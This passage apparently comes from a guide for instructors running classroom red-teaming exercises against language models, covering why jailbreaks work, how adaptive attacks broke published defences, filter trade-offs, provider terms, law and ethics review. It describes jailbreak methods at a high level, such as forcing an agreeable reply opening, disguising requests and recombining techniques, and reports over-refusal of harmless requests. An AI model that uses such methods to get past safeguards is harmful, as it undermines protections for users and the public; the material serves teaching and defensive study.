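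### Helpfulness against refusal

In *Jailbroken* (2023), the best-known account of jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues proposed that refusal training fails in two ways. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun with agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow. The fine-tuning experiments also showed that refusal depends on a reply's opening words, since models that had stopped refusing started again when researchers began the reply with an apology.

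The second is mismatched generalisation. A model gets its general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered. The model that students trained to decline questions about cheese, for example, might decline a question about cheddar in English but answer the same question in Welsh if all its refusal examples were in English.

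*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time will work in combination, because refusal training didn't cover the combination. The paper presents its results as support. But a combination may also work because it pushes harder on the model's helpfulness, so its success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

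In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested commercial models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They adapted most of their techniques from public sources but did not copy the original prompts, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording. If a reworded attack works after the original has stopped working, the patch was too narrow, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

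*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the theory a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't sufficiently understand why particular attacks succeed. To illustrate competing objectives, it gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an educational one, but such a request could equally succeed because refusal training didn't cover its wording.

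Students could try to tell the two apart with the cheese model. They would first find a disguise that gets past the rule, such as posing as a teacher preparing a lesson, then train the model to refuse cheese questions in that disguise. If the model learns to refuse them and still helps teachers with lessons on bread, a gap in the training probably explains the original failure. If it starts refusing teachers on every topic, the two aims are harder to reconcile.

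### One success is enough

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then after *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks can therefore be inadequate if an attacker can keep trying.

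Real attempts are seldom independent or equally likely to succeed. At the Madras game's average breach rate, the formula predicts that practically none of the defences would survive every attack. At least ten did, because some defences were much stronger than the average. Suppose one defence in ten fails against 10% of attempts and the other nine never fail. The average is still 1%, but the chance that any of 300 attempts on a randomly chosen defence succeeds is only 10%.

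Attacks also tend to hit the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random combinations of jailbreak techniques with those of combinations chosen by experts. They did this for ten pairings of one of the two weaker models with a subject, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The order of the pairings by success rate was almost the same for both sets of combinations, with a correlation of 0.93. The experts did far better, but apparently by exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. Similarly, a student who rephrases one idea a hundred times may have made only a few distinct attempts.

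Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt has a rising chance of success, and a method that works once may work again. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes a one-off toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, which gets a user past the safeguards throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak no longer has to start from a 1% chance of success with each new request.

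The defender can cut off repeated attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs 15 accounts to make 300 attempts. Most class games let players try as often as they like without penalty, which gives attackers an advantage they might not have against a well-monitored service.

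### What stricter filters cost

Suppose the assistant in the garden-shop example gets 10,000 messages a month, and ten of them are attempts to get the code word, "marigold". A filter catches eight of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the other messages, or about 100. A stricter filter catches nine but wrongly blocks 5% of the other messages, or about 500, many of them from customers asking about marigolds.

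share of blocked messages that were attacks = 9 / (9 + 500) = 1.8%

With the looser filter, the share was 8 out of 108, or 7.4%. The shop turned away about 400 more customer messages to stop one more attack.

A class can easily miss this problem if it tests a filter on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary questions. With 100 of each, the stricter filter would block 90 attacks and five ordinary questions, so about 95% of its blocks would be correct. With the same filter, that percentage would be lower in the shop, because attacks are much rarer there than in the test.

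Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, openly accepts this trade-off. Its Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave them a larger "safety margin" than it used for earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company knowingly blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests that could help either attackers or defenders, and it expects some false alarms even on routine work such as debugging. It doesn't say how many legitimate requests it turns away, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra protection gets in users' way.

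Many of the injections that got past the filters Nasr and colleagues tested looked like ordinary office instructions, so the filters couldn't have caught them without blocking many more harmless messages. Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that wouldn't explain how to buy a can of Coke.

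The trade-off should be easier in subjects with few legitimate uses, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. AISI often found it much harder to jailbreak models on biological misuse than on other subjects. But biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the difference may come from how much work developers put into defending it.

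### Why known attacks are a weak test

Students who build a filter tend to test it on the attacks that inspired it, so a good result shows only that the filter stops those attacks. An adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to 1883.

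Researchers working on image classifiers learned slowly that defences are hard to make robust. After learning that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, they proposed many defences, some at leading conferences, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. In 2017, two researchers got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. Classifiers trained on a fixed collection of altered pictures also failed on new ones. Developers got meaningful protection only when they searched for new alterations throughout training, and that protection covered only the kinds of alteration they had searched for.

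Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers of defences for language models then repeated the mistake. Many tested their defences on old lists of jailbreaks and injections. These prompts had worked on earlier models, but nobody had written them to beat the new defence, and some developers had used similar prompts to build it. Others ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

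The team chose 12 published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. The methods included calculations inside the model, programs that learned from their failures, and a contest with more than 500 people. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The table gives results for ten of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
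|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Above 90% each |
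| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original test where they could, and the tests differed. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a score that showed how suspicious each attempt had looked. They chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so the results are little help in estimating how long a less well-equipped attacker would need.

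MELON provides the most direct evidence of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped, but the defence was weak even when attackers didn't know how it worked.

People still did better than programs. On a selection of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every one. However, hundreds of people trying one after another have many more chances than any one of them. With image classifiers, by contrast, programs that needed little compute found attacks far more effectively than people could.

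A class can make its tests adaptive by having the defenders explain their finished system to another group, which then has an hour to revise its attacks. The Colorado Denver assignment comes close to this, and attackers in the SaTML contest could also adjust as they went. If an adaptive attack fails, the class still hasn't proved the defence safe, because a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

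### Where attacks have become expensive

Some commercial systems have nevertheless become much harder to attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort needed has varied. In its comparison of two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long. AISI credits extra layers of protection at several companies, including better refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks.

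The figure of 40 is limited evidence because it comes from only two models. The expert broke the first with a publicly known weakness but had to invent an attack for the second, so part of the gap comes from having to devise an attack rather than look one up. Having to invent an attack is still a real obstacle, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Timm and colleagues compared four models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, and estimated the cost of finding one by random search.

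| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The zeros are good evidence of progress against common attacks. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that they are "not a certificate of safety". When 1,000 random trials produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 working combinations could remain undiscovered.

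The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. This probably helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, even though AISI had developed one in six hours. According to The Decoder, AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected system, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

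GPT-5.6 has a similar history. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, summarises the system card in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. AISI reportedly found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated them before releasing the model. FAR.AI's result of zero came afterwards. This sequence suggests that testing and repair removed many accessible attacks, but it doesn't show how the released model would fare against another round of experts. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

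Layers help because an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers got past several filters at once, concluded that adding more filters doesn't make a system robust, though they agreed that filters stop unsophisticated attacks. AISI measured the effort needed to break a defence, and a defence can fail Nasr and colleagues' test while still taking more time to break than most attackers are willing to spend. Anthropic adds other kinds of layers, including access controls and monitoring after the conversation, which can catch an attacker whose prompt has already worked.

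A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. In data from a public contest, AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. It attributes most of the differences between systems to the work companies put into their defences. Open-weight models have gained the least protection, partly because users can switch off any external filter.

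### What a classroom break-in proves

One leaked code word disproves the claim that a system never leaks, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim that the system leaks rarely. Suppose a developer claims that 1% of attacks succeed, and a class gets one leak in 50 independent attempts. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, so the result is no reason to doubt it. If all 50 attempts fail, the true rate could still be around 6%, and higher for kinds of attack that nobody in the class thought of.

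A jailbreak's success also doesn't measure how much harm it could do. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks starts with how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has available. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however clever it is. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have rated highly, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

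Many class exercises aim to make a model leak its system prompt, but Anthropic's scale doesn't cover such leaks. The company publishes its own system prompts and doesn't try to keep users from extracting them. Other developers may keep private information in theirs, so how much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contained.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, has drafted a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that this scale also gives the most weight to the attacker's gain. The article adds that the Forum doesn't regard a jailbreak rated zero as harmless and says developers should still handle it through their ordinary policies. Both scales are drafts that cover cybersecurity, so a class that elicited a cruel or discriminatory reply would need another way to judge its seriousness.

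Students also cannot infer much about a leading commercial service from the small models that most classes attack, because such a service may add trained classifiers and account monitoring. Even two leading services can differ greatly, as the FAR.AI results show.

Feffer and colleagues criticise red teaming more broadly as evidence of safety. They examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, what it should look for or what organisers should report. Testers with little time sometimes focused on one type of harm because it was easy to elicit, and left more difficult ones unexamined. The findings did not lead a developer to withhold the model in any of the six cases. They conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly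 reassures people.

The criticism applies well to classroom exercises. Students usually have an hour or two, limited access and a reason to repeat whatever worked for a classmate. If they find nothing, a university or company shouldn't cite the exercise as evidence that a system is safe.

The same paper partly answers this criticism. In all six cases, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues want organisations to keep doing it alongside other tests. Red-teamers' findings can also lead to repairs, as the account of GPT-5.6 suggests, but that depends on the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that companies listen to his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how serious its findings are and don't promise to act on them.

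The usefulness of a classroom finding depends largely on what the students write down. Feffer and colleagues offer organisers a list of questions that would also suit a lab report, covering which version of the model the testers attacked, which safeguards were active, how much time and computing power the testers had, what instructions they received and what counted as success. They also recommend recording whether others can reproduce the exercise. If a student reports that a named model leaked a code word in three of 20 attempts, with no filter and after an hour's work, the next class can check that result.

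## Provider terms and the law

Students who write up a successful jailbreak of a commercial model may be documenting a breach of contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users to bypass their safeguards, and none promises an exception for coursework. Code-word games are less risky because students are trying to break the instructor's rule, not the provider's. Criminal law is a smaller concern for most classes, provided that their exercises completely avoid child sexual abuse material.

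### What the providers forbid

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The previous version applies until then. OpenAI's list of changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, mentions neither phrase, so both rules are probably older. OpenAI's terms of use also ban users from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", and the same clause appears in its *Education Terms*. A June 2025 copy of its agreement for business customers contains a similar clause. Buying access for students therefore doesn't automatically give a university permission to have them jailbreak the model.

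Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans bypassing the guardrails in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and lists "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. The policy also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bans "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", for example by manipulating a model into breaking Google's rules. Google adds that it "may make exceptions" on educational or scientific grounds, among others. This is the closest any of the three comes to covering coursework, but Google decides what qualifies and gives no way to apply. An instructor who relied on the exception might not learn whether it covered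 the class until Google had restricted somebody's account.

OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, sometimes under written terms. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes contracts with government customers.

The bans refer to the provider's own safeguards, guardrails or policies, so the natural reading is that they don't cover a game in which students attack an instruction their instructor wrote. In the garden-shop example, the instructor told the model to keep "marigold" secret. A student who extracts the word hasn't bypassed anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built to prevent harm, and the reply breaks none of their content rules.

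However, none of the policies confirms that reading, and automated monitoring may not follow it. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, gives prompt injection as an example of the attempts to bypass safety protections that Google's systems and reviewers look for. It doesn't distinguish between breaking a developer's harmless rule and breaking one of Google's. An instructor who plans to send thousands of attacks should describe the exercise to the provider beforehand and keep the reply.

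### Who holds the account

Students who use personal accounts bear the penalties themselves. Google sends a notice after a confirmed violation, and after repeated violations it may restrict the student's access to its AI products or to the whole Google account, which for many students also holds their email and files. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. It also says that running into a block isn't in itself a violation, so students needn't worry about one refused message.

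A student banned during an assignment can remain banned after it ends. Anthropic's policy prohibits a banned student from opening a new account or using a classmate's, and a classmate who shares an account with them also breaks the rules. Read literally, the policy would also prohibit a university from letting the student use Claude in a later course. OpenAI and Google accept appeals, but an appeal may well take longer than a one-week lab.

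With a course account, the instructor and everyone else who shares the account bear this risk instead. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) recommends a single account for a research programme with many members. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts reach an undisclosed rate of violations. One group that automates its attacks could therefore get the whole class cut off, so each group needs its own key, a log and a low spending limit.

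The account holder may also have duties to the students. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on its team and enterprise plans to tell their users that the Usage Policy applies to them. The June 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from letting minors use the services without a parent's or guardian's consent, and Anthropic has additional guidelines for products that serve minors.

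A provider's rules still apply when people use its model through another company's website. The Baldwin students asked for a malicious program through such a site. A class that did the same with Claude without permission would break Anthropic's rules on both malware and jailbreaks. OpenRouter, a reseller, requires customers to get approval before they attack any model because most providers' terms don't allow such attacks, according to an unofficial copy of its *Red Teaming* documentation.

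Instructors who build their own site with OpenAI's models may need the company's approval. OpenAI requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to run their features. A chatbot that guards a code word looks like an application, while a class portal that passes any prompt to any OpenAI model looks more like a service that needs approval.

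### Publicity is not permission

OpenAI's education newsletter featured Duke's Hack Your Grade, which runs on the company's GPT-4o mini, so OpenAI probably likes the idea. But the OpenAI interview doesn't mention permission or terms, and praise in a newsletter doesn't bind the staff who enforce the usage policies. If OpenAI did grant Duke an exception, it would apply only to Duke under OpenAI's rules.

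More likely, Duke didn't need one, because students were attacking Bent's instruction not to give A's. An instructor who kept the format but asked students to get forbidden content out of the model couldn't rely on that reasoning.

The grading may be harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy than the attack is. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in education without human review, and Duke's chatbot sets the student's mark. A single small assignment is probably not high-stakes, but an instructor could remove the doubt by checking the marks before recording them.

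### Routes that providers allow

Free research credit doesn't include permission to jailbreak. Anthropic normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in credit but tells red-teamers that they "are not exempt" from its Usage Policy. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 and also requires researchers to follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credit arrives four to six weeks after the decision. A class that applied in October would get its credit in January at the earliest, after most autumn terms have ended.

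Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which relax some filters for approved users whose legitimate work the filters would otherwise block. A security student might qualify to analyse malicious software with Claude, but approval wouldn't authorise the student to attack Claude itself.

Anthropic names two routes for jailbreak research. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an internal exemption. Others can apply to the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for reporting a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a copy of the protected model, which they may use only for authorised red teaming.

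Anthropic's bounty is a poor fit for a class because participants have to extract answers to harmful biological questions and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, so a student couldn't hand one in for marks or present it to classmates. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private scheme on biological risks, which also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. In July it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

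The public schemes are easier to join but mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI launched a safety bounty in March 2026 that excludes jailbreaks, including those that only make a model use rude language (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which planted text takes over another user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Portland State's planted Pokémon document teaches much the same technique on a system the instructors control. Google's scheme doesn't reward jailbreaks or prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google still wants people to report them.

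Contests suit students better. When a provider agrees to let players attack a model, as companies have for contests such as Gray Swan's Arena, students need only follow the organiser's rules. The permission covers only the contest's copy of the model, so a student who tries the winning prompt on the provider's ordinary chat service is bound by the usual terms.

A university can permit attacks on its own assistant, preferably in writing. The permission should specify the system, dates, accounts and kinds of attack it covers, and whom students should tell if they reach somebody's private data. But a university that rents the underlying model can't waive the supplier's rules. It can let students try to extract the assistant's system prompt, but they would also need the supplier's agreement to try to get weapon instructions from it.

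Local models avoid most of these problems because there is no account to suspend and no company watching the prompts, but the licence still applies. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a family of downloadable health models, bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" or to make the models, or anything derived from them, violate the policy. Derived models would include a student's fine-tuned copy. It is less clear whether training a model not to refuse counts as circumventing a "filter", since refusals are part of the model itself.

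Other licences are far more permissive. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the target in Princeton's homework, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Knowing that a model is "open" therefore doesn't tell an instructor which uses its licence allows, and licences can differ between versions from the same developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that Llama 2's licence contained a clause ending a user's rights if model outputs featured in certain intellectual-property lawsuits.

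| Target | Whose permission students need | What remains forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat service | The provider's, for any jailbreak | Attacks beyond those agreed; a new account after a ban |
| Instructor's application on a commercial model | The instructor's for a code word; the provider's too for attacks on its own safeguards | Output that breaks the provider's content rules |
| University assistant | The university's, in writing; the model supplier's too for attacks on its safeguards | Reading other people's data; disrupting the service |
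| Model in a private bounty scheme | The provider's, by accepting the applicant | Use for other purposes; disclosure without consent |
| Model in a contest | The organiser's, with the provider's consent | The same attack on the public service |
| Local model with a use policy | None, if the licence allows the exercise | Whatever the policy bans, in altered copies too |
| Local model under Apache 2.0 | None beyond the owner of the computer | Only what the law forbids |

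Illegal content stays forbidden in every row, whoever has given permission.

### When breaking the terms might break the law

Companies normally close the account of a user who breaches their terms. The law is unsettled on whether a jailbreak can also count as unauthorised access to a computer.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. This narrow reading should help a student who only types unwelcome prompts into their own account, because the account entitles them to send prompts. It would help much less if the attack made an agent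 open somebody else's files.

Longpre and colleagues take the risk of a lawsuit seriously, though they concede that applying the Act to attacks on AI models is complicated. In their most relevant example, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This shows that a provider may make that argument when a lot of money is at stake, but it's weak evidence that one would sue a student over a homework assignment.

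In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote safety. A student who extracts private data from a test system fits that definition fairly well, but one who gets a model to make a sexist joke may not have found a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing.

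Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Security researchers have long campaigned for a good-faith defence, which the original Act lacks. The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that involves breaking a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. According to its preamble, a breach of terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for a prosecution. Member states can pass stricter laws, so a European instructor still needs to check national law. Written permission from the system's owner helps under all of these laws because each offence requires unauthorised access.

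Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a model's refusal is such a measure, since most refusals have nothing to do with copyright. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because it attributed their difficulties to companies' control over accounts rather than to Section 1201. Criminal liability under the section requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain, which coursework rarely involves. EU and British law also protect technical measures but have their own exceptions.

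### Content that testers may not create

A provider can promise not to sue a class, but that doesn't make illegal content legal or prevent the state from prosecuting. Longpre and colleagues warn that asking a model for some kinds of content can be a crime even when done for red-teaming, especially with image and video generators.

Instructors should exclude child sexual abuse material from every exercise, even for students who only want to confirm that a filter works. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports them to the authorities, including when the material is AI-generated.

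The law on AI-generated sexual images of children varies by country. In the United States, such images are illegal if they use a real child's likeness or are obscene, but the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on wholly invented images in 2002, and courts are still working out how the rules apply to AI. British law covers computer-generated images that look like photographs, even if no real child was involved. EU law also covers realistic images, though member states have some discretion over wholly artificial images that a person makes and keeps in private. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting designated AI developers and child-protection bodies lawfully test models for this material, but the proposal would not cover a university class.

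British students can also break the law by saving a model's output. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research counts as a reasonable excuse, but a student who kept a model's bomb-making instructions as a trophy would struggle to rely on that defence.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

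Because of this uncertainty, Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. The promise covers bans as well as lawsuits because a company can close a researcher's account without suing.

In the legal part, the company would treat the research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it and promise not to sue. In the technical part, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an independent appeal, and restore accounts closed by mistake. Researchers would have to stay within the agreed systems, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone claiming protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, so the company wouldn't have to identify good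 researchers in advance.

The 23 authors based their case partly on their own experience and on informal conversations with colleagues. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. These examples don't show how common suspensions were, and the authors admit that their conversations missed researchers whom the rules had deterred entirely.

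Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The brief draws on the 2024 study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Providers have good reasons for caution. A student's jailbreak and a criminal's can look identical in a log, and Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty with protecting researchers' accounts is telling the two apart without notable cost. Attackers would pose as researchers if that were enough to avoid a ban. Volume is also a problem for Anthropic, which sometimes gets thousands of applications for research credit in a week and says it keeps participants under the ordinary rules so that it can sustain the programme.

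These reasons are stronger against giving accounts automatic immunity from closure than against promising not to sue, since a company that promises not to sue can still close an account while it investigates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) similarly argues for conditional protection and against blanket immunity. It adds that developers can already publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

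By late 2026, providers had adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's current usage policies also ban unsolicited safety testing, so it is still unclear whether a class exercise is allowed. Google now describes an appeal process, which the researchers had not found in 2024.

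Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) not to take legal action over good-faith research into ordinary security flaws, such as a badly configured website, but the policy excludes red teaming of the models. Anthropic still decides at its "sole discretion" who has acted in good faith, which is the feature of its earlier policy that Longpre and colleagues most wanted to change. The company also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but does not promise to protect the accounts of those who find them.

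HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's report names no company that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's questions. Anthropic runs its jailbreak bounty through HackerOne, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the standard.

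In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers themselves, using access keys that the provider could trace to each institution. This would suit courses particularly well, since a university could approve a class for a few weeks, with a fixed target and a list of banned subjects. The university would also be responsible for any misuse of its keys, so it would have to know what each class planned to do.

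## Approval, harmful outputs and the risk of misuse

The school or university, not the model's provider, is responsible for how the exercise affects students and what they do with the results, even when the provider has let the class attack its model. An institution's ethics review covers less of this than an instructor might expect, because it checks research on people and most coursework isn't that kind of research.

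### When a class becomes a study

In the United States, institutional review boards apply the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Under these rules, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom an investigator obtains information about through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The rules apply only to activities that are research and involve human subjects.

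A student who attacks a chatbot and reports the results is studying a program, even if a journal later publishes the report. An instructor who reads the reports to improve next year's assignment learns about people but isn't trying to produce knowledge that applies beyond the course. That changes when the instructor surveys the class to publish findings about how students learn, as Heverin did at the Baldwin School. An undergraduate who records classmates' reactions to offensive replies for a thesis is also doing research on people.

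The rules apply to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a private school may not be covered. Heverin got formal approval from Baldwin's senior leadership and doesn't mention a review board. A board must have at least five members, including one with no connection to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. A school's leaders know their students better than a board would, but they are judging a colleague's project in their own school.

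Many studies of teaching are exempt. The exemption covers research on normal educational practices in an ordinary educational setting, provided it is unlikely to interfere with what students are required to learn or with the assessment of their teachers. It includes comparisons of teaching techniques, so a trial in which some students attack a chatbot and others read a log of attacks could qualify. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that normal practices include established teaching methods and curriculum content. A code-word game resembles other computer security labs, but a board could reasonably doubt that getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse is an established method.

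Another exemption covers brief, harmless activities with adults who agree in advance, as long as the investigator has no reason to think they will find the activity offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game, so a code-word game with adult volunteers fits almost perfectly. An exercise that elicits insults about the volunteers' own background does not qualify. The records must also be anonymous or harmless to the participants if disclosed; otherwise, a board has to review how the investigator protects them. An attack log with names in it might not count as harmless, because an employer who saw that a student had asked for malicious software might judge the student without asking why.

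An instructor who decides to publish only after the course has ended may be able to use the existing logs. Such research is exempt if the investigator records the information without identifying anyone, doesn't contact the students and doesn't try to work out who they were.

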